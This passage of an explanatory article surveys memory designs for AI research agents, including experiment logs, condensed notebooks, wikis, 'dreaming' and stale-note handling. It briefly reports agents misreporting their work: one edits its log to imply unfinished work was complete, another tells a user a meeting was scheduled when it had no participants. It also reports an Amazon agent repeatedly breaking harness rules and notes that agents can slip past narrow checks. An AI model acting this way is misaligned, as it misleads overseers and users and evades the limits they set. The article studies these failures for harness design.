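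2. The agent can query the log up to five times. `history()` lists the score of every iteration, `code(33)` returns the exact program from iteration 33, and `result(33)` returns its full evaluation. The agent sees each answer before it chooses the next query, and it can stop early.
3. The agent writes the next program and a complete new notebook in one output.
4. The evaluator runs the program, and the harness adds the program and its result to the log.

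The agent writes the notebook before the evaluator has run the new program, so the notebook describes the attempt without its result. The agent sees the result in the next iteration, listed as the latest experiment, and has to add it to the notebook then. The log still has the result if the agent forgets to add it.

Under the prompt, the agent should record each approach's idea, best score, decisive code details, main lesson and status (promising, partial or ruled out). It should also work out whether a disappointing attempt was a coding error, a refinement that needs more testing or an exhausted approach.

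The queries don't use similarity search. Yuan and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't need it, because all the entries in a log concern the same task and evaluator and are numbered in order.

Most of the tests used problems from Frontier-CS, a benchmark of open-ended computer science problems that gives partial credit. On average, the two stores grew at very different rates:

| | Iteration 10 | Iteration 30 | Iteration 50 |
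| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 124.9 kB | 329.4 kB | 543.3 kB |
| Notebook | 4.2 kB | 4.8 kB | 4.9 kB |

By iteration 50, the log was 111 times as long as the notebook. On some other tasks, the notebook shrank as the agent merged old entries. At about four characters per token, the 543 kB log is roughly 136,000 tokens, which would fit in a one-million-token window. The notebook's purpose is therefore to save money and keep the model's attention on what matters, rather than to make the record fit in the window.

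### Returning to iteration 33

In one of the problems, the agent had to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible relative to the area the points enclose. Thirteen points form 286 triangles, and enlarging the smallest one often makes another the smallest.

Early in the run, a program that used a symmetric arrangement crashed because it set nine limits for ten parameters. The agent wrote in its notebook that the crash was purely a bug and that the idea was untested. It then fixed the bug and raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894. This is a better note than "avoid EMA" in Li and colleagues' file, where a bug became a reason to drop the method.

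The notebook also kept plans for later iterations. After iteration 20, it listed several ideas to try if progress stalled, including simulated annealing (a search that sometimes accepts a worse solution) and a construction in polar coordinates. The program from iteration 33 used versions of both and scored 0.9452.

None of the 43 attempts after iteration 33 beat its score. The notebook after iteration 50 listed iteration 33 as "the anchor" and recorded why several later attempts had dropped to 0.857. They had added search stages that used up the time limit before the proven stages could finish. At iteration 77, the agent requested `code(33)`, kept that program's method and added two techniques. The new program scored 0.9473.

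This would hardly have been possible with the notebook alone. The notebook recorded many of the settings of iteration 33, including some random seeds, but an average log entry for this problem was about 9 kB, nearly five times the length of the whole notebook.

The example is weaker evidence of the notebook's value. The harness shows the number of the best iteration at every step, so the agent could have found iteration 33 without any notes. One of the two added techniques was basin hopping, which shifts a solution at random and then refines it again. The notebook after iteration 50 had listed a form of it as ruled out. Perhaps the agent tried a different form, or dropped the entry in a later rewrite. If it had taken "ruled out" literally, it would not have written its best program. The gain was also only 0.2%, in a single run.

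### What each part contributed

Yuan and colleagues compared LabBook with three evolutionary systems, which keep a pool of programs and have the model modify a few selected ones. They tested two inexpensive models on 49 Frontier-CS problems and averaged the results of three runs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LabBook finished 6.1 points ahead of the best rival on a 100-point scale, but cost about a third more. When every system was limited to $0.35 per problem, its lead was 2.0 points. With Qwen 3.6 Flash, LabBook finished 6.9 points ahead and reached the best rival's final score at about half the cost. It also had the best or joint best score on all nine further tasks in mathematics, computer systems and scheduling with DeepSeek, and on seven of them with Qwen.

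Rereading the log is cheap only if the provider discounts text it has already processed. In the DeepSeek comparison, two-thirds of LabBook's tokens qualified for a 98% discount. At full price, the cost per problem would have risen from about $0.31 to $0.51, which is more than the best rival's cost. LabBook still did better in the Qwen runs, which had no such discount.

The ablation is more informative for the design of memory. It used the nine further tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30 iterations.

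| Version | What the agent could see | Score | Mean cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | Latest experiment, notebook, up to five queries | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| No notebook | Latest experiment, up to five queries | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Full history | Every earlier program and evaluation | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Top-scoring run only | Latest experiment, notebook, best program and its evaluation | 0.941 | $0.150 |
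| No retrieval | Latest experiment, notebook | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory | Nothing from earlier attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

The tasks are scored in different units, so Yuan and colleagues divided each version's score on a task by the best score among the six versions, then averaged the results over the nine tasks. A score of 0.998 means the complete system was the best or very close to it on every task, not that it nearly solved them all.

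Losing access to the log, which holds the exact record, lowered the agent's score by 0.093, almost five times the 0.019 drop from losing the notebook. Without the notebook, the agent still kept about 85% of the advantage that memory gave over independent attempts. This is consistent with Goyal and Ray's finding that most of the loss in condensed notes comes from writing them.

Removing retrieval hurts partly because the agent then has the full code of only its latest attempt. If that attempt failed, the agent can see the best program only as a short description. A version that always saw the top-scoring program recovered 0.035 of the 0.093 lost without retrieval. Letting the agent choose which records to read recovered the other 0.057.

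Using the full history cost more than twice as much as the complete system and gave worse results than queries with no notebook. After 30 iterations, the logs for these tasks were 258 to 785 kB, or roughly 65,000 to 200,000 tokens, so the history probably fit in the context window. The poor results are more likely due to context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its input gets longer.

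The most serious limit of these results is that two tasks dominate the averages. On the triangle problem, the complete system scored 0.945 and the version without retrieval scored 0.633. On a vehicle-routing problem, they scored 0.994 and 0.667. These two tasks account for more than three-quarters of the drop in average score when retrieval is removed. On the other seven tasks, the averages work out at about 0.973 for the version without retrieval and 0.994 for the version without the notebook, so the order is the same but the gap is much smaller. Yuan and colleagues report no repeated runs for the ablation, so some of that gap may be luck.

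The evaluators were also fixed and automatic, so a score from iteration 5 could be compared directly with one from iteration 77, and the log contained no mistaken reports of results. By contrast, in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten weeks of training runs, many differences were close to noise and the protocol changed between phases. Yuan and colleagues leave noisy and partly observed research to future work.

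The ablation may understate the value of a notebook in a longer project. With 30 experiments, five queries can cover a sixth of the log, and a list of scores is enough to choose from. If the log held 10,000 experiments, `history()` would return 10,000 scores with no description of what each experiment tested, so an agent would need some condensed text to know where to look.

### Findings, patterns and principles

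A LabBook notebook serves a single run on a single problem. A research group that moves from one problem to the next needs lessons that hold more widely. QMatSuite, a platform for simulating materials that Huang (2026), in *From Experiments to Expertise*, describes, grades its notes by how general they are:

- A finding comes from one calculation. For example, a standard approximation overestimates the spacing of atoms in gallium arsenide by 1.6%.
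- A pattern combines several findings, such as that this error grows with atomic mass across a family of compounds.
- A principle is a general rule.

Agents working on calculations recorded findings but no patterns across 398 working sessions, although the platform reminded them to record what they had learned in 85% of those sessions. They made 95% of their entries in a batch at the end of a session. Huang then started a separate session with a 12-word request to review the findings and summarize any patterns. In under three minutes, the agent turned 25 findings on 19 semiconductors into three patterns. A weaker model given the same findings arrived at the same three themes.

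Huang concludes that synthesis needs its own sessions because a calculation takes up all of an agent's attention. That may be true, but agents were reminded to record errors and numerical results, and were asked for patterns in the reflection session. They might also have written patterns at the end of a working session if the reminder had included them. Either explanation gives harness designers a reason to ask for synthesis explicitly, as Safdar and Saadeldin did when they had their agent periodically rewrite its synthesis document.

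A pattern omits the circumstances of each calculation, but in QMatSuite it cites the findings behind it by identifier, so an agent can look them up. Condensing the findings took very little effort. Checking the notes takes more, because a wrong finding can spread to other work.

Huang measured this by having an agent compute a magnetic property of nickel, which takes six linked calculation steps. The agent could use notes from earlier work on iron. With no notes, it needed 14 attempts, seven of which failed. With 15 unreviewed notes, it needed nine, three of them caused by one bad recommendation. With 21 notes from a reviewed collection, it needed three, and none failed. Each condition had only one run, and the reviewed collection was also larger, so review may not explain the whole difference.

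The iron work shows how valuable a single finding can be. In the first session, the agent spent about three hours and 14 attempts finding out why its answer was always zero. One of the programs silently treats iron as non-magnetic unless the user sets a starting value again at a later step. Agents in the next two sessions read a note about this before they began and avoided the problem. The error relative to the published value fell from 47% to 13% and then to 3%. The third agent also spent 19 more hours refining its result, so the memory doesn't explain all of the improvement.

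The bad recommendation came from the third iron session, when the agent found that an unusually low energy cutoff gave the answer closest to the published value and advised keeping it low. A review session checked this advice against the agent's data and official tutorials, found that the close match was accidental, and replaced the note. In six further sessions on iron, the agent still copied the old cutoff from the best-scoring result, despite the warning. On nickel it had no earlier result to copy, so it reasoned from the general notes and chose a sound value.

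Access to the exact record made the agent worse in this case, whereas it helped in LabBook. This is probably because LabBook's evaluator measures exactly what the agent is supposed to improve, so copying the top-scoring program is a good place to start, while the best score on iron was partly luck. Machine learning experiments are often closer to the iron case, since the best of many noisy runs has usually been lucky too.

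### Retrieving similar cases

Case-based reasoning condenses much less, since it keeps whole solved problems. When the agent faces a new problem, it retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises it to fit and retains the outcome as a new case. Stocker added such a memory to Microsoft's R&D-Agent, a system for data science competitions. Each case combines a description of the problem, a summary of the solution, the full code and measures of quality such as the validation score.

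The main risk is what researchers call swamping: as cases accumulate, searching them can take more effort than they are worth. Stocker's system therefore puts each new case through five quality checks and removes near-duplicates. Stocker contrasts this with Memento, an earlier system that keeps every case. Another predecessor, DS-Agent, keeps a case only if it improved performance, which limits the size of the store but discards negative results.

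Stocker tested the memory on two competitions, with four random seeds and eight rounds of improvement each. In one, a prediction task about the passengers of a fictional spaceship, accuracy averaged 81.47% with case retrieval and 80.98% without it, and varied less with retrieval. In the other, on the properties of materials, the agent improved more without retrieval because it explored more widely. This is a plausible drawback of the method, since an agent that starts from an old solution has less reason to look elsewhere. With only four seeds, neither result is strong evidence.

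The retrieved cases were very similar in meaning to the agent's problem (0.88, where 1 is identical), but the code the agent then wrote was much less similar to theirs (0.31). Stocker takes this as a sign that the agent borrowed ideas instead of copying. However, all the cases came from the same competition as the problem, so the high similarity in meaning is unsurprising. Stocker has not yet tested whether cases from one competition help with another, and that kind of reuse is the main reason to keep cases for the long term.

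Other work provides some evidence of such transfer. According to Stocker, weaker models using DS-Agent's stored scripts produced working code on the first attempt 36% more often on average. In MARS, a system that reuses lessons within a run, 63% of the lessons the agent applied came from a different branch of the search. An agent that sees only the direct ancestors of its current program would have missed those lessons.

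### Dreaming

An agent can also leave most of the sorting until a session is over. Anthropic uses the term "dreaming" for a background process that reads old sessions and reorganizes the memory while the agent is idle. The company announced the feature for its Managed Agents service in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’ so they don’t sleep on the job*, 2026). A dream takes an existing memory store and between one and 100 past sessions, according to the blogger kenhuangus. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights, then writes the result to a separate store. The original store is unchanged, so a bad result does no permanent damage.

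The delay helps because some of what matters is already known by the time a dream runs. The dream can also check a note against the transcript, the full text of the session that produced the note.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes tests of dreaming on several collections of documents. The largest, from Stainless, a software company Anthropic had bought, contained about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account in Chinese, explains how agents running on Claude Opus 5 turned the files into a wiki of linked topic pages. Over 128 sessions, they wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and compared claims with the original files. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

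Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
| --- | --- |
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the wiki | 61% |

The ranking is the same as in LabBook. Access to the originals helped more than the condensed version, even after 128 sessions, and using both worked best. Using both beat search alone by eight percentage points, but that is two questions out of 25, so the gain is promising but imprecise.

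The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when the agent had search as well. As a rough estimate, if each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, building the wiki would have taken 64 million, and the agent would have to answer 3,200 questions to save that many. The better answers may justify the expense, but a wiki that an agent consults a few dozen times will not save money. Updating the wiki as the project grows would also use more tokens.

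### When a wiki helped and when it didn't

The wiki's benefit depended on whether the required facts were spread across several files. In a test about company mergers, more than half of the 24 questions required facts from several files, and many also required judgment or arithmetic. Answers based on the wiki met 87% of the criteria, compared with 73% for search, figures that *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. In another legal task, the agent could usually find each required fact in a single file, and the wiki gave no clear gain.

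Some questions about a research log, such as "What did the run with Mixup at 0.4 score?", can be answered from one entry, which a tracker query will find. Answering "Does regularization help more as the model grows?" requires comparing many entries from different phases, none of which may contain the word "regularization". An agent is more likely to need a condensed text for questions like the second. This is an extrapolation, because none of Anthropic's document tests involved machine learning experiments.

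A wiki can also fail to condense its sources. Agents built 68 pages totaling 203 kB from ten documents totaling 115 kB. The wiki was 1.77 times as long as the documents, so an agent reading all of it would have been better off reading the originals.

In a task about contracts, condensing lost essential details. Several agents building a wiki wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries, and a brief based on the wiki contained only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failures and revise the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. According to Lorica, the brief then contained all 57 facts. Because Claude had based the revisions on failures in this same task, the score doesn't show how well the instructions would work on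 new contracts. In a research log, numbers and settings are the equivalent of contract terms, so a summary should copy them exactly and link each one to its run.

Some of the condensed text goes straight into the context. As 机器之心 explains, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kB of MEMORY.md into every session, and this part serves as an index to the rest. These lines take up context space each time, and any mistake in them is loaded too. Part of dreaming is keeping the file short by moving details elsewhere and leaving links.

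### Condensing in advance or on demand

In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026), who writes for the software vendor Hatchery, argues against most of this preparation. Kumar had an agent query its own event log with SQL and text search. The agent matched or beat specialized memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and its results improved with stronger models. With strong models, dreaming added nothing to what the agent could get from the logs. Kumar argues that a summary written in advance discards information before anyone knows what the next task will need, while an agent that searches the log can condense what it finds for the task at hand.

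The LabBook ablation supports keeping and querying the exact record. It gives less support to doing without summaries, since the notebook still raised the score slightly. Anthropic's wiki also improved on search alone with Opus 5, a strong model. The results may differ because an agent's own event log is in order and fairly uniform, while 350,000 company files are not. The log of a single research project is closer to Kumar's case, and the records of a whole laboratory are closer to Anthropic's.

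Access to everything an agent has written is not necessarily useful either. A developer whose company had built a product around old transcripts reports that searching them gave no benefit on software tasks when agents had other sources of context (theahura, 2026, in *Agentics*). Automatic reviews of the transcripts did not help much unless a human took part. This may not apply to research, because in software the code and its tests contain most of what the next session needs, while research code does not once the agent has reverted its failures.

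Kumar proposes a compromise in which nobody can alter the event log and any summaries are built as views of it. If a summary is wrong or omits something, an agent can write a new one from the same log. Storage is hardly an obstacle. At LabBook's average of about 11 kB per experiment on Frontier-CS, the text record of 10,000 experiments would take about 110 MB, much less than a checkpoint of most language models.

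## Notes that are wrong, out of date or ignored

A note can be wrong when the agent writes it, become wrong when the project changes, or be correct but have no effect on the agent's next experiment. An event log that nobody can alter still contains any errors the agent wrote in it. The remedies can conflict, because a harness that makes agents follow their notes does more damage when the notes are wrong.

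### False from the start

*The Agentic Researcher* describes an agent whose experiment ran out of GPU memory, which led it to conclude that the method "doesn't scale". The agent later found that the code was building a large matrix unnecessarily. After it fixed this, the method ran and significantly improved on the baseline. If the session had ended at the crash, the log would have contained a negative result for a good method, and later agents would have had little reason to try it again.

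The guide's remedy is to treat a crash as a bug rather than as evidence that the idea is bad. Before reporting a scaling limit, the agent must try to reduce memory use, for example by processing the network's layers one at a time. It must also label each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified, so that it can tell guesses from tested results in a later session.

Wrong measurements are harder to notice than crashes. In another of the guide's examples, the agent changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, and the scores happened to improve. *Agon* (2026) describes a large automated research system whose agents for weeks interpreted inflated success rates as gains. The developers also discovered that the system had drafted a paper that relied on a baseline it had never fully measured.

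A wrong baseline affects every later comparison. Suppose a model's true loss is 3.12, but an unfinished evaluation gives 3.20. Any variant that scores between the two looks like an improvement, although it is worse than the original model. The agent keeps one such variant, which has wider layers, and notes that wider layers help. Correcting the baseline later doesn't correct that note. *PACMI* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by tracing which entries depend on an outdated one, so that the system can retire them too.

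Agents also record things that their sources don't contain. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of memory for changing facts, the model GLM-4.6 added outside knowledge to its notes, such as the team a cyclist joined after the period in question. That fact was true, but answers based on GLM-4.6's notes were 61% correct, compared with 83% for a smaller model's notes. A research agent could similarly write that 2,000 warmup steps work best, only because many papers use that number, and a later session could mistake the note for an experimental result.

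Later edits can make an honest log misleading. In a transcript from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, an agent logged that it had not launched one configuration. About 330 steps later, it edited the log and wrote that no attempted item remained incomplete. This may be literally true, since the agent hadn't attempted that configuration, but a reader would probably assume the work was finished.

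### Several explanations for one failure

Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* that agents often misdiagnose failed experiments because they write a single reflection and act on the possible cause it gives as if it were established. In their system, SAGE, a model instead proposes three to five explanations, each citing evidence from the run, and a separate critic scores them. A fixed rule then determines whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or abandon the hypothesis. Under this rule, a valid but weak result isn't enough to abandon a hypothesis.

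SAGE produced usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with five for a version that used single reflections. But SAGE also has a separate repair step for runs that produce no measurements, which could account for much of the difference. The result is so far better evidence for fixing crashes before interpreting them than for comparing several explanations.

SAGE also checks the numbers in a draft's tables against the measured values and removes any it can't verify. A harness could do the same for a research log if every entry cited its run record. This would catch a miscopied score or the wrong seed in the earlier warmup example, but not the mistaken "doesn't scale" conclusion, because the run record would show a real out-of-memory crash.

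### True when written

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when remembered facts change. In each of 50 runs with different random seeds, a program worked through 160 tasks, choosing a tool for each and remembering which tools succeeded. Partway through, the correct tools changed without notice.

| Memory | Success after the change |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.9% |
| Keep every entry | 21.0% |
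| Replace an entry after a new success | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

Keeping every entry was worse than having no memory, because the program kept retrieving the old tool. Replacing entries didn't help either, because the program replaced an entry only after it found a tool that worked, and the old entry prevented it from finding one.

TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim about it. It also counts how often later evidence has supported the entry (s) or contradicted it (f), and estimates the probability that the entry is still valid:

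```
q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By this rule alone, an entry with 20 confirmations would survive 48 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires an entry if its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, falls below 0.34. If the recent window contains only three outcomes, two contradictions are enough. TEPA moves retired entries to an archive, where people can inspect them, and can restore an entry if its old value becomes correct again.

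The 21% figure doesn't predict how a language model would perform, because the program in this test followed simple fixed rules and a language model might question an old note. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when the memory kept every version and 89.0% with TEPA, but keeping only the latest version also scored 89.0%. TEPA's more complicated method is useful mainly when nobody announces the change. TEPA scored only 4% on questions that required combining several facts.

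The keys are also much harder to define in research. "Mixup hurts" and "Mixup helps" contradict each other if the key is just "Mixup". If the key includes the model and dataset, both can be true, as they were when Safdar and Saadeldin's agent moved to a larger model. A system would retire valid findings if its keys were too broad, and would never detect a contradiction if they were too narrow.

### Language models and outdated notes

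*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also rely on outdated experience. In one example, an agent scheduled a meeting through a calendar service that listed participants under `attendees`. The service then renamed the field `guests`. The agent received the new definition with its next request but wrote `attendees` anyway. The service ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

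The researchers tested six models on several such changes. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with valid experience succeeded every time, agents with no experience 63% of the time and agents with outdated experience 23% of the time. Outdated notes from an earlier session caused less harm than outdated experience in the same conversation, but they still lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid notes. A training library that silently changed the meaning of a setting could mislead a research agent in the same way.

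Telling the agents about the update raised success only from 46% to 50% when the documentation was complete. Telling them to read back the saved result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91%, but took more than twice the usual number of model calls. For a training job, the equivalent would be checking the settings in the run record soon after the job starts.

An agent can also go wrong when the current fact is in its context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four statements with each question. Replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the correct one lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. This is a good reason to keep obsolete entries out of the agent's context, but software does not yet find them reliably. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), one memory system marked 5,968 entries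 as stale when only about 102 were, yet kept an obsolete claim active after 72% of changes.

If a system deletes entries it judges wrong or out of date, it can't recover the ones it misjudged. When *StaleBench* had a model review the five nearest stored facts each time a new one arrived, the model deleted some that the new fact didn't affect. *MoM* (2026) recommends keeping replaced entries as history, so that the system can reopen a decision that turns out to be wrong.

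Another approach is to monitor the files that a note depends on. *EA-Graph* (2026) links each claim that a coding agent has verified to the specific values and logic the claim depends on. After an update, it classifies the claim as unaffected, affected or undetermined from the available evidence. Monitoring whole files is simpler, but it flags most claims after any change. In a research project, a note about a baseline could be linked to the scoring function and the dataset version, so that a change to the plotting code would not trigger a new run.

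### Useful histories and noisy ones

Notes can also mislead when they were right about an earlier task but don't apply to the current one. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with coding agents on real software projects. The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first solved several tasks from a project while one of five memory systems took notes. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent a new task from the same project.

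The table shows averages for the five systems. The hard tasks are ones the agent usually failed without memory, and the easy tasks are ones it usually solved.

| Tasks | Earlier tasks in memory | Solved without memory | Gains from memory | Losses with memory | Solved with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 133 hard | Related only | 35.3% | 11.7 points | 7.1 points | 39.9% |
| 133 hard | Related and unrelated | 35.3% | 11.5 points | 8.0 points | 38.8% |
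| 50 easy | Related only | 94.0% | 3.4 points | 2.5 points | 94.9% |
| 50 easy | Related and unrelated | 94.0% | 3.2 points | 3.7 points | 93.5% |

Adding unrelated tasks hardly reduced the gains but increased the losses. On the easy tasks, the extra losses made having memory slightly worse than having none. The differences are small, and one percentage point on 50 tasks is half a task. Some of the losses are also due to chance, since an agent doesn't always solve the same task twice.

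Chen and colleagues examined failures on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They found 115 failed runs in which a memory had visibly led to the mistake. The most common problem was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program, often after the agent had found the right file. The least common was following a remembered solution even when the evidence contradicted it, which occurred most often with long project histories.

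Showing the agent full transcripts of earlier tasks instead of notes reduced its steps by about 34% compared with no memory, but did not remove the risk. On the easy tasks, losses rose from 0.7 to 4.2 points when the transcripts included unrelated work. A complete record preserves the conditions under which a solution worked, but the agent still has to compare them with the current task.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

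Chandran and colleagues report the clearest case of research agents repeating known failures. They adapted Karpathy's autoresearch to two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, each developed by a separate team.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find books a customer may buy next | Sort books into a hierarchy of similar groups |
| What the agent could change | The whole training script | Settings and model architecture |
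| Time per experiment | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| Experiments | More than 60 in 6 runs | More than 150 in 15 runs |
| Best score relative to the hand-tuned version | 1.82 times | 2.11 times |

The research was productive, although System A's figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average was 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. Repeated failures mattered much more in System A, where an experiment cost about 760 times as much as one in System B.

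Both systems kept findings as well as instructions in autoresearch's `program.md` file. In System A, each new job started with the discoveries of earlier jobs, and the agent's prompt included its best script and summaries of recent experiments. In System B, a human updated the file between runs. This file contained the rule against retesting 100 epochs, which the agent broke at least six times.

System A's agent reintroduced a prohibited file-system operation six times across four iterations, before any training had finished. Over the whole project, it also spent roughly five iterations on configurations that the record already listed as failures. At 9 to 19 hours per iteration, those would have taken 45 to 95 hours on several GPUs. Six repeats in System B would have taken at most about five hours on one GPU.

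### Missing, overlooked or argued away

Chandran and colleagues give three causes: the context window can't hold the full history, there is no lasting memory of negative results across runs, and the agent tends to rationalize. But the rule about 100 epochs was in a lasting file, so the second cause can't explain why the agent broke it. The agent may not have had the rule in its context, may have overlooked it, or may have decided that it didn't apply.

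| Explanation | 100 epochs | Prohibited file-system operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule not in context | Unlikely if the harness loaded the whole file | Plausible, because messages between agents were failing |
| Rule overlooked | Possible | Possible |
| Rule argued away | Some evidence | No reported evidence |

The evidence for rationalization is the agent's claim that the context was different this time, which suggests that it knew about the earlier failures, at least in those cases. But a model can choose an experiment for other reasons and write the justification afterwards. The claim may also have been reasonable, because System B moved to a much larger dataset and later to different input data, and either change can affect how many epochs cause overfitting. The project retested its main architectural decisions on the larger dataset before keeping them.

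The file-system case looks more like a communication failure. A separate reviewing agent was supposed to find problems for the main agent to fix, but at that time it returned malformed messages 14 times in a row. The main agent may never have received a usable correction. If so, better notes would not have helped unless the harness also checked that they arrived.

The number of repeats is hard to interpret too. Six tests in 150 experiments is 4%, so the agent may have followed the rule most of the time. The paper doesn't date each test, and some may have taken place before the rule existed. Even a 4% failure rate would matter over a long project, though, because the agent would break the rule about 40 times in a thousand experiments.

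A harness could separate these explanations by saving the exact prompt for every experiment and having the agent list the relevant rules before it proposes anything. If the rule was in the prompt but missing from the list, the agent probably overlooked it. If the agent listed the rule and broke it anyway, reviewers could check its stated reason.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, agents stopped following an instruction that was still in their context. When the system prompt told them to check the documentation before writing, they did so in 98% of the first tasks but only 4% of the final ones. When the same instruction appeared next to the final request, every agent checked. A harness could therefore put the few rules relevant to the next experiment beside the request for it, instead of relying on a long file loaded at the start.

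### Checks, reverts and a critic

Chandran and colleagues replaced the failing reviewer in System A with an agent called the Code Fixer, which rewrites each training script before the run instead of sending comments to the main agent. In its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have left an eight-GPU job running on one GPU for more than ten hours. They report that no further iterations were lost to communication between agents.

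System B used automatic reverts instead. If a change made the program run out of memory, the harness restored the earlier version, which happened in four of 21 iterations in one run. Reverts are sensible when experiments use few resources, but they don't stop the agent from trying the same failed change again.

System A also had a critic that intervened only when the best score had improved by less than 8% over five iterations. It wrote two to five sentences suggesting a different direction. A three-iteration window had triggered the critic too often because of noise, and an eight-iteration window had wasted computing time. The harness removed the advice after the next successful experiment so that it couldn't become a permanent rule.

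In the most successful case, the critic told the agent to improve its input data instead of its model. The share of next purchases that appeared among the system's six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations and later reached 6.90%. The agent had stalled at 4.17% before the team added the Code Fixer and the critic, but they were added one after another, so each version also benefited from earlier work. The critic addresses stagnation, and the study doesn't show that it made the agent follow its notes.

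### Rules in code

The harness can fully enforce the limit on epochs by checking the proposed settings before each run and rejecting any with 100 epochs or more. This works even if the agent has forgotten the rule or found an argument against it. The harness can also prevent the file-system operation by removing the agent's permission to perform it.

Enforcing a rule in code is better than writing it in a note when a program can recognize a violation and when breaking the rule would do serious harm or be hard to undo. A rule that protects the test data is a good example. A rule such as "don't spend too long on small variations" needs judgment, although a harness can enforce a rough version by counting attempts. Agents can also get around a narrow check without intending to. A check that blocks runs of 100 epochs or more would allow a run of 99, or two runs of 50 in which the second continues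 from the first.

When code enforces a rule, the agent also loses the chance to discover that the rule is wrong. If a harness had banned the method that ran out of memory in *The Agentic Researcher*, the agent would not have found the unnecessary matrix. The missed discovery would be hard to notice, because a blocked experiment produces no result to check the rule against.

Agents may follow an outdated prohibition without checking it, even when they are free to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six short notes and let them check the original records behind two of them. One note prohibited a discount because it had lost customers, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models checked that note in about one case in five, and about three-quarters of their decisions followed the outdated rule. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks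 to show them the newer record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with it, compared with 34 of 150 when the models chose which notes to check.

The models in Nakayashiki's test obeyed a prohibition they should have questioned. Amazon's agent broke one it probably should have followed, perhaps because it had more than 150 opportunities to do so, while each model in Nakayashiki's test made one business decision. The study also shows that a link to the original record isn't much use unless something prompts the agent to open it.

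Adding the date of the latest record to every note did little to change which notes the models checked. A one-sentence instruction to prioritize notes that restrict an option under consideration worked much better, and raised the share of decisions that agreed with the current record by 89 percentage points. A review date that only sits in a file will therefore probably have little effect, and the harness should act on it. Here is an invented rule for System B in a form that a harness could use:

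```
RULE      Reject runs of 100 epochs or more
REASON    Validation score fell after epoch 60
EVIDENCE  Runs b031 and b044
SCOPE     1 million books, text-based input
REVIEW    When the dataset or input data changes
OVERRIDE  One test run, with a written reason
```

When the project moves to ten million books, the harness would suspend the block, show the agent the two runs and allow one new test. If the model overfits again, the agent would add the new run and extend the block's scope. In System B, the test would take less than an hour on one GPU. In System A, it could take 19 hours on several GPUs, so a human might reasonably want to approve it first.

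## Persistent and reset agents compared

An agent that does better on its fifth task than on its first may have learned something from its notes, or the fifth task may just be easier. A paired comparison separates these explanations. The same agent attempts the same tasks twice, with the same time for each. In the persistent run it keeps its state from one task to the next, and in the reset run it starts every task afresh. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on each task as a simple difference:

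```
gain = score in the persistent run − score in the reset run
```

A difficult task lowers the scores of both the persistent and the reset agent, so comparing the two cancels out most of the effect of difficulty. Tracking a single agent over time does not. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) ran models with no memory on a series of puzzles in which each type appeared eight times. The models did worse on the repeats than on the first encounters, presumably because the later puzzles happened to be harder. On that series, an agent with a useful memory could have appeared to learn nothing.

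A positive gain shows that the state helped, but not which part of it did. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the state may include the conversation, the condition of the agent's tools and its external memory. A gain can also come from a weak reset run. If a harness makes an agent perform poorly whenever its notes are missing, the notes will look valuable even if the model would do just as well without the harness. Lenton and colleagues therefore also test the model on its own.

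### Nine streams of research tasks

Continual AutoResearch, by Qin and colleagues, applies the paired design to machine learning research. In each task, the agent gets a dataset and usually 30 minutes. It can write code, train models and submit any number of solutions, but must choose one as final. The evaluator scores every solution on hidden test data after the run, so the agent never sees those scores.

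The tasks come in nine families, each a fixed sequence of three to five related tasks:

- Three families of synthetic classification tasks, in which the data stay the same but the thing to predict changes.
- One family in which the agent has to find the formula behind noisy data.
- Three families of forecasting tasks, on electricity transformers, road traffic and energy systems.
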